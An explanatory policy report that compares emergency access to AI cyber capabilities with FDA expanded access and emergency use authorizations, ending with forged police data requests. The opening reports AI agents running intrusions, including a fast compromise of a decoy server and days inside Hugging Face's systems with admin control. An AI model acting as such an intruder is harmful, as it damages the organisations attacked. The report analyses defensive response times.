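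AI agents are shortening some attacks further. Columbus (2026) reports in *AI agents are making security’s breakout-time metric obsolete* that in July an agent completed a full attack on one of Amazon's decoy servers in 12 minutes and 42 seconds. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers told Columbus that agents issue about 1,500 commands an hour, compared with dozens for human attackers. CrowdStrike is moving away from breakout time because its executives think there is hardly any interval left to measure.

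These figures need some caution. CrowdStrike has a commercial reason to stress speed because it sells protection against fast attacks, and its average covers only criminal intrusions that it observed. A decoy server exists to attract attackers, so it is weak evidence about a well-defended network. Palo Alto Networks, a competitor, measured a later stage of the attack and found that intruders in the fastest cases it investigated took 72 minutes to go from first entry to stealing data. Even so, Anthropic's two-day target is about 40 times as long as that and about 100 times CrowdStrike's average breakout time, a gap too large for any plausible measurement error to close.

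However, an attack continues after the intruder reaches a second machine. Hugging Face says the agents spent roughly two and a half days inside its systems. They gained administrator control of several of its server clusters in under 13 hours, according to the timeline Willison published. If Hugging Face had applied for access when the break-in began on Saturday, July 11, a two-day answer would have arrived on Monday, about when the team shut the intruder out. An answer within seven business days could have come as late as July 21. The team hadn't yet connected its alerts that Saturday, so any application would have gone in later.

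Defenders can be slow as well, even when they detect an attack quickly. On September 21, attackers used two previously unknown flaws to get into the ticketing system of the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a volunteer-run nonprofit, and AI agents carried out the rest of the attack. Columbus reports that the institute took 19 minutes to detect the intrusion, 19 hours to begin responding and another nine hours to contain the attack. Its volunteers had to assemble in person, so a company with a permanent security team should respond faster. Even so, the institute finished in about 28 hours, much less time than a two-day review would have taken.

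An answer that takes two days would still help with later work, such as testing patches and restoring systems, but it would come too late for the first hours, when responders most need help reading the attacker's commands.

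## How does drug law let one patient have an unapproved drug in an emergency?

US drug law has a published emergency route, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's access programmes lack. If a patient may die within hours, a doctor can phone the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines for sale in the United States, and ask to use an unapproved drug. Treatment can start as soon as an official agrees, and the doctor then has about three weeks to submit the written application.

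A patient can get an unapproved drug in an emergency through the emergency form of expanded access, also known as compassionate use, which lets patients receive an investigational drug outside a clinical trial. An investigational drug is one that the FDA has not yet approved, usually because its manufacturer is still testing it. Human trials normally start by testing the drug's safety in a few dozen volunteers and end by testing its effects on hundreds or thousands of patients. According to GAO's *Investigational New Drugs* (2017), an audit of expanded access by the US Congress's watchdog, about ten of every 100 drugs that enter the first phase of trials are approved. A patient who gets a drug early may therefore get one that is ineffective or harmful.

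### The conditions for an exception

The current rules come from a final rule in the Federal Register (2009), which replaced the FDA's earlier provisions on treating patients with investigational drugs. They form subpart I of part 312 of the agency's regulations. The FDA explains how it applies them in its guidance, *Expanded Access to Investigational Drugs for Treatment Use* (2026).

Every request must meet four conditions. The patient must have a serious or immediately life-threatening disease, and there must be no comparable or satisfactory treatment. The possible benefit must justify the possible risk, given how dangerous the disease is. The exception must not interfere with the trials that could get the drug approved.

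The last condition protects future patients. Patients who join a trial may receive a placebo, whereas expanded access guarantees them the drug. If too many choose expanded access, the trial may not find enough volunteers to show whether the drug works. The FDA therefore generally expects patients to try for a place in a trial first.

The rules allow exceptions of three sizes and require more evidence as the number of patients grows. The waiting times in the table apply to a new application, and the FDA can shorten them.

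| Size | Main extra conditions | Wait before treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Individual patient | The drug probably poses no greater risk than the disease, and the patient cannot get it through a trial or another programme | None after authorization in an emergency, otherwise 30 days |
| Intermediate-size group | Enough safety evidence to justify a trial of about the same size, and early signs that the drug works or a plausible reason why it would | 30 days |
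| Treatment protocol, for widespread use | The company is running a controlled trial aimed at approval, or has finished its trials and is actively seeking approval | 30 days |

No fixed number of patients separates the two larger sizes. A company that already has permission to test the drug can also add an expanded access plan, or protocol, to its application. Such plans for one patient or an intermediate-size group can start without the 30-day wait, once the company has filed them and an ethics board has approved them.

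### Who has to agree

A request for one patient normally starts with the treating doctor, who must judge that the drug is probably no more dangerous to the patient than the disease. The doctor then asks the manufacturer to supply the drug. If the company agrees, it writes a letter that lets the FDA consult the confidential file the company has already submitted on the drug's manufacture and toxicity. Without the letter, the doctor would have to provide this information, and few doctors would have it.

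The FDA decides next. It may know more than the doctor, and sometimes more than the company, about how a drug has affected other patients. It can refuse a request based on that information but usually cannot share it with the doctor, because it belongs to a company.

An institutional review board (an ethics board) also has to approve the treatment. It mainly protects the patient's rights and welfare, which includes checking that the patient has given informed consent. A majority of the board ordinarily has to meet, but for a single patient outside an emergency, the FDA lets the chair or another designated member agree alone if the doctor asks.

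The doctor, the FDA and the company must each consent separately. The doctor hasn't seen the unpublished trial data, and the FDA can't promise that the company has any of the drug to spare. The FDA also can't order the company to supply the drug, even after approving the request.

### A request by telephone

The emergency procedure is for a patient who needs treatment before anyone could file a written application. The FDA takes this to mean within a very limited number of hours, or before the next working day if the need arises outside office hours. A drug that slows a fatal disease over months does not normally qualify. If the FDA decides that a case is not an emergency, it can still consider the case as an ordinary request, with a wait of up to 30 days.

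The doctor first needs the manufacturer's agreement, because the FDA's time limits all apply to cases where the company has already agreed. The doctor then contacts the FDA by telephone or another rapid means, and treatment can begin as soon as an official reviews the case and authorizes it. The doctor still needs the patient's informed consent, with a few exceptions.

The doctor must notify the ethics board within five working days of the start of treatment and file the written application within 15 working days of the FDA's authorization. If the FDA authorizes a drug on a Monday evening and the patient receives it that night, the doctor has until the following Monday to notify the board and two more weeks to file the application, ignoring public holidays.

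In 2016 the FDA introduced a shorter form for doctors, with 11 items instead of the 26 on the form that companies use. The FDA estimates that it takes 45 minutes on average to complete. That is a long time when a patient is dying, so in an emergency the doctor files the form after treatment begins.

During treatment, the doctor must quickly report any serious and unexpected reaction that the drug may have caused. The doctor must also keep records of what happened to the drug and, when treatment ends, send the FDA a written summary of the results, including any harm. Treatment that lasts a year or more requires annual reports.

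An emergency authorization covers one patient and generally a single course of treatment for a stated period. A doctor cannot add a second patient by amending the first patient's application. A hospital that has used a drug in an emergency without its ethics board's prior approval generally needs that approval before using the same drug again, which stops it from using repeated emergencies to bypass the board. However, the FDA does not intend to refuse a later emergency request on the grounds that the board had no time to meet.

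The emergency procedure postpones the written application and the ethics review, but the manufacturer and the FDA must still agree before the patient gets the drug. The procedure also relies on medical licensing done years earlier, because only a licensed physician can give the drug. The official who answers the telephone has to assess an unfamiliar case, but does not have to check the caller's medical qualifications from scratch.

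### Speed and approval rates

The FDA answers emergency requests quickly. GAO analysed the agency's records for fiscal years 2012 to 2015 and found a median response time of less than a day for more than 2,300 emergency applications. The slowest one that the FDA allowed took 25 days. The records give response times in days, so they don't show how many hours a typical doctor waited. FDA officials told GAO that they try to answer within hours. In testimony covering roughly the same years, the FDA said it usually granted emergency requests immediately over the phone.

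Non-emergency requests for a single patient took longer, with a median of three days at the FDA's drug centre and 19 days at its centre for biologics, which covers products such as vaccines, blood plasma and gene therapies. The median for groups of patients was the full 30 days.

The FDA also allows nearly every request it receives. The table adds figures from a ten-year review of its drug centre's decisions, which appears in slides from the National Academies, a body that advises the US government on science. It also includes the agency's latest published count, from FDA's *Expanded Access (Compassionate Use) Submission Data*.

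| Source | Requests covered | Number | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | All types, fiscal years 2012–2015 | 5,753 | 99.0% |
| GAO | Emergency requests only, same years | 2,451 | 99.4% |
| FDA | Single patients, fiscal years 2010–2015 | 7,176 | 99.1% |
| National Academies | New applications to the drug centre over ten years | 8,922 | 99.3% |
| FDA | Emergency applications, fiscal year 2023 | 770 | 100% |

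The first four rows overlap in time and draw on the FDA's own records, so they don't independently confirm each other. They count permissions and don't show how many patients recovered. The rate seems to have lasted, though. The Reagan-Udall Foundation, a nonprofit that Congress created to support the FDA, still reports about 99% in its slides *Expanded Access* (2026).

### Is the FDA a rubber stamp?

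An agency that approves 99% of requests might be checking nothing, or it might be receiving almost no bad requests because a doctor and a manufacturer must agree to each one first. Doctors have little reason to apply for patients who plainly don't qualify, and a company's refusal normally stops a request from going ahead. GAO noted that little is known about how many requests companies turn down, so nobody can calculate what share of patients who ask for a drug receive it.

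The FDA can also improve a request instead of refusing it, which an approval rate doesn't show. Doctors can consult its reviewers before they file, and reviewers can use their knowledge of a drug to make a treatment plan safer. In the ten-year review, the FDA's drug centre put 24 non-emergency requests for single patients on hold and later allowed ten to proceed.

The best evidence that the FDA does not approve applications automatically comes from fiscal year 2018. FDA's *Expanded Access (Compassionate Use) Submission Data Archive* records that the biologics centre allowed only 52 of the 123 non-emergency single-patient applications it received that year. Many were for the same product, and the FDA had concluded either that its risks were unreasonable for these patients or that it had too little information to judge. Without those applications, the centre's approval rate would have been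 91%.

None of those refusals involved an emergency, however, and the centre allowed all 162 emergency applications for single patients that it received in the same year. In the ten-year review, the drug centre denied only 38 emergency requests, and the most common reason was that the case was not an emergency. A denial for that reason concerns which procedure applies and is little evidence of how closely anyone examined the drug. An official on the telephone has only a short time and a doctor's verbal account, and may find it very hard to refuse a patient who is about to die.

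The figures are therefore consistent with either careful review or fairly automatic approval. They show more clearly that a fast final check can work with few refusals if earlier checks are good. The same approval rate would be alarming if anyone could phone the FDA without a doctor's licence or a company's letter.

### The manufacturer's veto

The manufacturer's decision is probably the most important filter and the least visible. GAO asked nine companies, not a representative sample, how they made it, and their reasons are plausible. They considered the patient's condition, the possible benefit and whether a trial was available, much as the FDA does. They also had concerns of their own. Early in development, a company may have made only enough of the drug for its trial. A small company may not have the staff to both run a trial and answer requests. One company worried that giving the drug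 to one patient would oblige it to give the drug to everyone who asked.

Some companies feared that a bad reaction in a very sick patient would count against the drug when the FDA reviewed it. The FDA says it knows of no case in which such a reaction prevented approval. Its drug centre received nearly 11,000 requests over ten years, and harm to patients under expanded access led it to pause only two companies' development programmes, both temporarily. But GAO found that the agency had poorly explained how it uses evidence of such harm, and a company that doesn't know how the regulator will treat a bad reaction has a reason to refuse access. The FDA's current guidance states more explicitly that the agency does not intend to delay or refuse approval solely because of harm that occurred under expanded access.

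Refusing a patient can also hurt the company. One company told GAO that a refusal could bring bad publicity on social media and drive away investors. This gives patients with a large public following an advantage over equally sick patients without one.

Since 2016 the law has required companies to publish their policies on expanded access for drugs for serious diseases. A policy must include contact details, the procedure for making a request, the general criteria for judging requests, and how long the company expects to take to acknowledge one. It does not have to promise a date for the decision, and publishing it does not oblige the company to supply the drug to anyone. Having the contact details can still save a doctor time in an emergency.

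### Sharing out a scarce drug

A company that cannot supply a drug to everyone has to choose which patients get it. In 2015 Janssen, a drug company owned by Johnson & Johnson, was receiving many requests for an experimental cancer drug and asked a committee at New York University's medical school to help it choose fairly. The committee consisted of medical experts, bioethicists and patient representatives.

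The committee met weekly and reviewed requests with the patients' names removed, which could reduce the influence of a patient's fame or a successful online campaign. It compared each request with criteria it had written and advised Janssen, which made the final decision.

Between July and December 2015, the committee reviewed 76 requests and recommended that Janssen approve 60, all of which it did. The committee did not recommend about a fifth of the requests it saw, while the FDA refuses about one in a hundred. One drug over six months is limited evidence, but the difference is consistent with most refusals happening before a request reaches the FDA.

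GAO doesn't report whether the committee's choices led to better results for patients than Janssen's own choices would have, and that would be hard to test. The arrangement shows that a company can let outsiders judge requests without giving up its product or its veto. But a weekly meeting is too slow for someone who needs a drug tonight. In an emergency, the criteria are probably the more useful part of the model, because a committee can write them in advance and a person on call can apply them at any hour.

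### When thousands ask at once

The single-patient procedure suits rare cases, but in the Covid-19 pandemic huge numbers of people had the same life-threatening disease and no approved treatment. Emergency applications to the FDA for single patients rose from 566 in fiscal year 2019 to 8,071 in fiscal year 2020, and the FDA allowed all but ten of the 2020 applications. Most of the increase was at its biologics centre, where the number rose from 141 to 6,292. The FDA's figures do not name the products, but doctors were then treating patients with blood plasma from people who had recovered, which probably accounts for much of the rise.

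These figures suggest that the FDA could keep approving requests during a surge, although they don't show how long callers waited. Manufacturers had more trouble keeping up with requests. The drug company Gilead made remdesivir, an antiviral that doctors hoped would work against Covid-19. It received requests for individual patients faster than it could process them. In March 2020 it stopped accepting most new requests, except those for pregnant women and for children with severe illness.

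Gilead moved other patients to group protocols, in which a hospital can treat many patients under one plan. The company and the FDA review the plan and its eligibility rules once, and doctors then check each patient against those rules. A single ethics board can cover all the participating hospitals. Under the FDA's guidance, the agency may ask a company for a group protocol if it expects several emergency requests for similar patients, and a group can be as small as two people.

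Counting applications can greatly understate how many patients get drugs through group protocols. Between 2012 and 2015, about 96% of requests to the FDA were for single patients, but one company told GAO it had treated 400 people under a single treatment protocol. The FDA told GAO it did not count the patients in such groups, so more people may have received drugs through group protocols than through single-patient requests.

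The change can leave patients without the drug while the company writes a protocol and enrols hospitals, even if they would have qualified for an individual exception. Patients who fall just outside the eligibility rules may still be unable to get it afterwards. Gilead reduced this problem for children and pregnant women by making an exception for them. It could also have prepared the group protocol earlier, before the individual requests became unmanageable, although it would have had to guess how quickly the disease would spread.

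An AI developer that reviewed emergency requests one at a time could have the same problem if attackers began exploiting a flaw in software that thousands of companies use. In medicine, the emergency use authorization is a still broader exception for declared emergencies. The FDA issued one for remdesivir in May 2020.

### Removing the regulator's permission

Some campaigners see the need for FDA permission as the obstacle. The Goldwater Institute, an Arizona think tank that favours limited government, wrote a model state law called Right to Try, and 37 states had passed laws like it by June 2017. The laws covered drugs that had completed the first phase of trials, and protected doctors and manufacturers from some lawsuits and licensing penalties. The institute argued that this protection would make both more willing to help.

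The federal Right to Try Act of 2018 lets a patient with a life-threatening disease receive certain investigational drugs without approval from the FDA or an ethics board. The patient must have run out of approved treatments, be unable to join a trial, and give written informed consent. The drug must have completed the first phase of trials and still be in active development. The doctor must agree, and the manufacturer can refuse, as it can under expanded access.

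Supporters of the Act argue, partly on principle, that a dying adult should not need a government agency's permission to take a risk that a doctor and a manufacturer are both willing to support. The agency's review takes some time even though it almost always ends in approval, and the forms may discourage doctors who have never used the system. Some doctors and patients told GAO that the process was confusing, and a few still found the FDA's revised form and website hard to understand.

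Opponents doubted that the state laws would help many patients, since the laws did not require companies to supply anything. They also feared that patients would underestimate the dangers. Completing the first phase of trials is a low bar, since about 63 of every 100 drugs go on to the second phase and most of those later fail. The federal Act sets the same bar and lets the company decide whether to supply the drug. It also removes the reviewer most likely to know of harm to other patients when the doctor does not.

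Doctors and companies appear to have rarely used the federal Act. The annual reports that manufacturers must send to the FDA have covered only a few drugs each year. By comparison, the FDA received about 2,300 applications and protocols for single patients under expanded access in fiscal year 2023. Most doctors and companies seem to have kept using expanded access, which goes through the FDA, even though the law no longer requires this for many of their patients.

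This low use would be expected if the FDA were seldom the main cause of delay. In an emergency the FDA usually answers within a day and almost always agrees, so skipping it saves little time. The company must still agree to provide the drug, and companies' reasons for refusing, such as short supply and the risk to a trial, have little to do with the FDA's permission. But low use does not prove that the FDA is seldom the main cause, because hospitals may have their own rules against treatment without an ethics review, and companies may prefer to have the FDA share responsibility if something goes wrong.

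Ethics boards can also cause delays, at least outside emergencies. Some see an expanded access request only once every few years and don't know the procedure, according to the WCG Foundation, a nonprofit that works to protect medical research participants. When GAO reported in 2017, the foundation was recruiting boards that would promise to answer a single-patient request within 72 hours. To speed up reviews, it planned to use a standard form and boards that had seen such cases before.

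## How does drug law open access to everyone in a declared emergency?

When thousands of people need the same unapproved drug, vaccine or test, the FDA can issue an emergency use authorization (EUA). Doctors and hospitals across the United States can then use the product without a separate request for each patient or an ethics board's approval. An EUA is the closest legal precedent for a class-wide authorization, which temporarily opens access to a category of users, such as all incident response firms, during a declared emergency. The FDA relied heavily on EUAs during the Covid-19 pandemic, with one outstanding success and several bad mistakes.

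### Three decisions before anyone gets access

The power comes from section 564 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Congress added the section in November 2003 for military emergencies only, according to the notes in the U.S. Code's *Authorization for medical products for use in emergencies*. The Project BioShield Act of July 2004 extended it to domestic and public health emergencies. For civilians, section 564 covers only biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear threats and the diseases they may cause. A new virus counts as a biological threat.

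Three decisions have to come before anyone can use the product.

| Decision | Who makes it | What they must find |
|---|---|---|
| Determination | The secretary of homeland security, defense or health | An emergency or serious threat exists, such as a risk of attack or a dangerous epidemic |
| Declaration | The health secretary | The circumstances justify emergency use of a type of product, such as tests |
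| Authorization | The FDA | A particular product meets the legal criteria |

For Covid-19 tests, the health secretary made the determination and the declaration on February 4, 2020. The declaration only allowed the FDA to start authorizing tests, and the FDA can issue many EUAs under one declaration.

The law can apply before an emergency starts. According to FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization* page, the health secretary found in August 2025 that there was a significant potential for an emergency involving the New World screwworm, a fly whose larvae eat living flesh.

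Separating the decisions lets a politician judge whether there is an emergency and a scientific agency judge whether a product is worth using. But the separation is weaker than it looks, because the law gives both powers to the health secretary, who has delegated the power to authorize products to the head of the FDA.

### The "may be effective" standard

FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization of Medical Products and Related Authorities* (2017) explains the four criteria that must hold before the agency can authorize a product for emergency use. The threat must be able to cause a serious or life-threatening disease. It must be reasonable to believe that the product may be effective against that disease. The product's known and potential benefits must outweigh its known and potential risks. There must be no adequate, approved and available alternative, although an approved product in short supply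 can count as unavailable.

"May be effective" is a lower standard than the FDA applies to ordinary approval, which usually requires well-controlled trials. For an emergency use authorization, the agency considers any available trials, along with laboratory experiments, animal studies and reports on individual patients. It sets no general minimum for evidence and judges each product case by case. In 2020 the FDA used this standard to authorize both a vaccine tested in about 44,000 people and a malaria drug whose main clinical support was two reports on about 120 patients.

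The FDA attaches conditions to each EUA. As far as the emergency allows, it must make sure that people receiving an unapproved product know its main risks and benefits, how much remains unknown, and that they can refuse it. This replaces the fuller informed consent that the FDA's rules normally require for an experimental product. The agency must also require reports of harmful reactions, and the manufacturer must keep records. The FDA can limit who distributes the product, who administers it and which patients receive it. The law lets the FDA decide whether to require anyone to collect data on how well the product works.

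An emergency use authorization (EUA) lasts until the declaration ends or the FDA revokes it. The agency can revoke an EUA if the product no longer meets the criteria or public health requires it, though patients who have already started treatment may continue. It must publish its reasons for authorizing a product and for revoking the authorization.

Declarations used to expire after one year unless the health secretary renewed them. Congress removed that limit in 2013. The government must now review each EUA periodically and, after a year, explain to the manufacturer in writing what is preventing ordinary approval. A declaration can no longer lapse by accident during a pandemic, but an exception now continues unless somebody decides to end it.

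### Reviewing the evidence in advance

The FDA estimates in its guidance that a request for an emergency use authorization (EUA) takes an average of 85 hours to prepare, compared with 45 minutes for the form that requests a drug for one patient. The EUA request must describe the product, how it is made, and all the evidence for and against it. Few companies could put this together from scratch in the first days of an emergency.

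The FDA therefore encourages companies to send their data before an emergency is declared, in what it calls a pre-EUA submission. FDA staff review the data, ask for what is missing and help draft the information sheets for doctors and patients. When an emergency comes, the company files a formal request that refers to the earlier material. The FDA says it can then issue an EUA within hours or days. An early submission does not guarantee authorization, and the FDA may take longer over a product it has not seen before.

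Since 2013, government bodies have also been able to ship and store an unapproved product before an emergency, as long as nobody uses it until the FDA allows its use. They must keep records showing that they are only holding it. A city could therefore have an unapproved antidote in its warehouse on the day of an attack and use it as soon as the FDA gives permission.

The FDA can issue an emergency use authorization (EUA) in advance if the health secretary has declared a sufficient threat. It expects to do this mostly for products in the late stages of testing. It may end an advance EUA if the company stops working towards ordinary approval, so that the EUA doesn't become a permanent way around that process.

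### Peramivir in 2009

The FDA issued its first emergency use authorization (EUA) for an unapproved drug during the H1N1 influenza pandemic, according to Birnkrant and Cox (2009). The drug was peramivir, an intravenous antiviral still in trials. Patients on ventilators often could not take the antivirals already in use against H1N1, which were a pill and an inhaled drug.

Some doctors had already obtained peramivir through individual emergency requests. Richard Whitley, an infectious disease specialist, said this took 48 to 72 hours (CIDRAP News, *Emergency authorization for peramivir draws fast response*, 2009). The FDA issued the EUA on Friday evening, October 23. Doctors could then fax forms to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, which was to send the drug from the national stockpile within 24 hours of approving a request.

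Peramivir reached patients quickly, but nobody could establish whether it had helped them. The CDC estimated that at least 1,274 patients received the drug, more than 1,100 of them within 24 hours of the request, according to CIDRAP News' *Impact of IV peramivir use in 2009 pandemic unclear* (2012). About 16% died, while published studies of patients hospitalized with H1N1 reported death rates of 14% to 46%. The patients in those studies may have been more or less ill, so the comparison proves little. When the CDC asked doctors for details of their patients, only 12% replied. The agency knew which hospitals had the drug because it had handled every request itself, but it had no reliable way to collect results.

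Andrew Pavia, an infectious disease expert who reviewed the data, suggested sending a reporting form with each delivery and setting up research networks before the next emergency. He also thought the FDA might have acted too late, because it issued the EUA near the peak of the pandemic's second wave. In 2014 the FDA approved peramivir for uncomplicated influenza, according to the review *Peramivir*, but not for the severely ill patients the EUA had covered.

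### Covid-19 vaccines

For Covid-19 vaccines, the FDA asked for much more than the law required because millions of healthy people would receive them, and a healthy person has more to lose from a harmful product than a dying patient does. In guidance published in June and October 2020, the agency asked for a vaccine to be at least 50% effective in a large trial, and for at least half of the participants to be followed for two months after their last dose. Companies and the public therefore knew the standard before the trial results were available.

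Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech applied on November 20. In their trial, 8 people who had received the vaccine developed Covid-19, compared with 162 who had received a placebo, an effectiveness of 95%. A panel of outside advisers discussed the data in public on December 10 and voted in favour. The FDA authorized the vaccine the next day, three weeks after the application. It could move quickly because the trial had already shown that the vaccine worked. The agency gave the vaccine ordinary approval in August 2021.

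The EUA made further research harder. Pfizer soon offered the vaccine to the volunteers who had received the placebo, because it was hard to justify withholding it. The trial then gradually lost the comparison group it needed to measure the vaccine's longer-term effects.

### Too strict, then too loose with tests

The FDA made two opposite mistakes with Covid-19 tests, and the first was allowing too few. In early February 2020 it authorized the CDC's diagnostic test, which detects a current infection, and expected it to meet the country's early needs. For weeks, many laboratories could not get the test to work and had no other authorized test to use. *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies To Address the Need* (2022), an audit by the HHS Office of Inspector General, found that the FDA was slow to notice the problem, partly because it had little contact with the laboratories.

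Declaring an emergency had made matters worse. Hospital and university laboratories often develop their own tests, and the FDA normally lets them do so without review. Once the health secretary had declared an emergency, the FDA expected each laboratory to obtain an emergency use authorization (EUA). FDA Law Blog's *FDA, Testing, and COVID-19* blames this policy directly for the early shortage. Its writers are lawyers who represent companies the FDA regulates, so they have reason to prefer lighter rules. But the inspector general's account of the failed CDC test supports at least part of their complaint.

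The FDA then loosened its rules on March 16, letting companies sell antibody tests, which detect a past infection, without an EUA and before the agency had reviewed them. A company only had to check its own test and notify the FDA, which listed the product on its website.

The number of companies planning to sell such tests rose from 37 after two weeks to 164 by the end of April, Fierce Biotech reports. West, Kobokovich and colleagues (2021) report in *Antibody (Serology) Tests for COVID-19* that some sellers had previously marketed scar lotion or "male enhancement powder", and that some falsely advertised FDA approval. They also report that the city of Laredo, Texas, spent $500,000 on tests whose maker promised they would correctly clear 97% of uninfected people, when the true figure was close to 20%.

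The FDA tightened the rules on May 4. Makers now had to apply for an EUA and submit data showing that a test detected at least 90% of past infections and gave a negative result for at least 95% of people who had never had the virus. The National Cancer Institute, a government research body, checked tests independently.

Even a test that just met these standards could mislead people. If 50 people in a group of 1,000 had been infected, the test would identify 45 of them but also give false positives to about 48 of the other 950. More than half of those who tested positive would never have had the virus. Many of them might have believed they were immune and taken fewer precautions, while politicians were promoting antibody tests as a way to reopen the economy.

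By spring 2021 the FDA had barred 240 antibody tests from distribution, but West and colleagues found that it had not recalled those already sold. Quartz's *The FDA regrets flooding the market with Covid-19 antibody tests* reports that the agency had also sent warning letters to 15 companies and put 88 foreign companies on an import inspection list. Two senior FDA officials, Jeffrey Shuren and Timothy Stenzel, later called the March policy "flawed". The trade publication MD+DI quotes them as saying that, given what they knew by then, they would not have allowed the tests on the market without review.

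### Hydroxychloroquine

On March 28, 2020, BARDA, a federal office that develops emergency medicines, asked for an emergency use authorization (EUA) to treat Covid-19 patients with hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine, two closely related old malaria drugs. The FDA granted it the same day.

The FDA (2020) later summarised the evidence as mainly laboratory experiments, a brief report on 100 patients in China, and a French report on 20 patients who were not randomly assigned to treatment. Some countries already recommended the drugs, and doctors knew their side effects well from using them for other diseases. The FDA limited the EUA to hospital patients who could not join a trial.

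The FDA revoked the EUA on June 15, about 11 weeks later. The most important new evidence came from RECOVERY, a large randomized British trial. Among 1,542 patients who received hydroxychloroquine, 25.7% died within 28 days, compared with 23.5% of 3,132 who received usual care. The difference could have been due to chance, but the results ruled out any worthwhile reduction in deaths.

Besides the new data, another reason was that FDA staff looked again at the laboratory research and concluded that the recommended doses were too low to act against the virus. Doses high enough to do so would probably have been toxic. Some of the studies behind this conclusion were available in March, so the FDA might have found the problem before authorizing the drugs if it had taken longer to review them.

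The EUA itself produced hardly any useful data. Doctors were supposed to report what happened to each patient. By late May, the national stockpile had sent about 2.4 million courses of hydroxychloroquine to state and local authorities, but BARDA had received results for only 1,763 patients. Nobody knew how many courses had reached patients, so the share of doctors who failed to report is unknown. The reports included no untreated patients for comparison, so more reports might not have settled whether the drug worked.

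After the FDA revoked the EUA, US doctors could generally still prescribe hydroxychloroquine for Covid-19, because it remained approved for malaria, lupus and arthritis, and doctors can generally prescribe an approved drug for other diseases. The revocation mainly stopped the government from supplying it for Covid-19.

The original decision had some merit. Many doctors were already prescribing the drugs, which made them harder to get for lupus patients and for trials. President Trump was also promoting hydroxychloroquine. BioPharma Dive reports that Rick Bright, then BARDA's director, called the EUA a compromise meant to "rein in" that promotion. An EUA limited to hospitals was safer than the unrestricted use Bright feared. But the FDA's authorization may have persuaded some people that the drug worked, and we can't measure that effect well.

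### Convalescent plasma

Political pressure was more open over convalescent plasma, taken from the blood of recovered patients. In August 2020 the FDA put a planned EUA on hold because the evidence was weak. According to West and colleagues, Trump condemned the delay. The FDA issued the EUA on August 23, and Trump announced it at the White House the day before the Republican convention opened.

The evidence came from patients who had received plasma under expanded access, with no untreated group, so researchers could only compare patients whose plasma contained many antibodies with those whose plasma contained few. In one analysis, 8.9% of the high-antibody group died within a week, compared with 13.7% of the low-antibody group. This is a relative reduction of about 35%, but an absolute reduction of roughly five deaths per 100 patients.

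Stephen Hahn, the FDA's commissioner, confused the two figures at the announcement and said plasma would have saved 35 of every 100 patients. After outside scientists objected, Hahn admitted the next day that the criticism was justified. RECOVERY later tested plasma in more than 11,000 patients and found no benefit. In both groups, 24% of patients died within 28 days. The FDA narrowed the EUA in February 2021 and again that December, when it limited plasma to patients with weakened immune systems.

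The health department also overruled the FDA directly that August by announcing that it could no longer require laboratories to get approval before using tests they had developed. West and colleagues mention speculation that this was retaliation for the delay over plasma. Whatever the motive, the decision showed how easily the department could override the FDA's judgement.

### The case for acting on thin evidence

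Critics of these decisions usually say that the FDA let products through before anyone knew whether they worked. Its defenders can reply that waiting can also lead to deaths. In February 2020, an imperfect second diagnostic test would probably have been better than the CDC's unusable one, because health officials could not see where the virus was spreading without testing. Peramivir reached many patients late. Britain authorized the Pfizer vaccine nine days before the United States did, when more than 2,000 Americans were dying of Covid-19 each day.

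A patient harmed by a bad drug can complain to the newspapers, but nobody can identify the patients whom an earlier authorization would have saved. This gives regulators a reason to be too cautious, and the "may be effective" standard partly offsets that caution.

However, acting early helps only if the product is better than doing nothing. Hydroxychloroquine was not, and false results from antibody tests were arguably worse than no results. Limited evidence is easier to accept when no alternative exists, the likely harm is small and someone will soon find out whether the product works. The early diagnostic tests came closest to meeting all three conditions, since a laboratory could check a test against known samples within days. Hydroxychloroquine mainly failed the third condition, and the FDA had to rely on a foreign trial to learn whether the drug worked.

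### Why some mistakes were easier to undo

The law applied the same standard to the Pfizer vaccine and to hydroxychloroquine. A large part of the difference between the two authorizations was that the FDA had published what it wanted from vaccine makers before it had any results. Published criteria make it much easier for outsiders to see when an agency has given in to political pressure, though they don't prevent that pressure.

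The FDA could correct its mistake over hydroxychloroquine within three months because RECOVERY, a randomized trial, was already running. Reporting duties were a poor substitute for a trial. They failed for both peramivir and hydroxychloroquine, and even complete reports would have lacked a comparison group. When a product is scarce, choosing recipients at random can be a fair way to share it and also shows whether it works.

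Emergency access was also easier to reverse while the government still controlled the supply. It could immediately stop sending hydroxychloroquine from the stockpile, but it did not control antibody tests that companies had already sold to clinics and cities.

The peramivir EUA lapsed in June 2010, when the emergency determination behind it expired. None of the Covid-19 exceptions had a fixed end date. Shuren and Stenzel wrote that the FDA had planned to reconsider its antibody policy after authorizing several tests. The policy stood for seven weeks, and the FDA changed it after reports of fraud and questions from Congress. A fixed end date might have forced an earlier review.

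Publishing the reasons for a decision helped outsiders find errors. The FDA had released its analysis of the plasma data, so scientists could check Hahn's claim immediately. They could check much less about the antibody tests on the FDA's website, because the agency had not reviewed them and many makers had published no data.

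## How have emergency exceptions been abused?

The FDA's mistakes over hydroxychloroquine and antibody tests were mostly errors of judgement by the regulator. Exceptions can also fail when somebody invents an emergency, when users start to use the exception routinely, when a company exploits it for publicity, or when the wrong person gets access. Cases of each come from policing, medicine and AI.

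These cases can show which check failed and how long it took anyone to notice, but not how often people abuse exceptions. Calculating a rate would require counts of all exceptions and of the abused ones, and an organisation that believes a false request will normally record it as genuine. Journalists and prosecutors also concentrate on the worst cases.

### False emergencies

Police who want a customer's details from a technology company normally need a subpoena or a search warrant signed by a judge. If someone's life is in danger, they can send an emergency data request instead. It needs no court order, and the company decides whether to answer.

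In mid-2021, Apple and Meta gave customers' addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses to hackers who had forged emergency requests, according to Claims Journal's *Apple and Meta Gave User Data to Hackers* (2022), which cites three people with knowledge of the matter. Axios' *Apple, Meta gave info to hackers who forged legal request* (2022) adds that Snap received a similar forged request. At least some of the data was used for harassment and financial fraud, according to Input's *Meta and Apple both complied with fake law enforcement data requests*.

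Krebs on Security, a cybercrime news site, reported in March 2022 that the hackers were breaking into the email accounts and websites of real police departments and governments. A company that checked the address on a request would therefore have found a genuine one, but it could not have told from the address whether a police officer was using the account.

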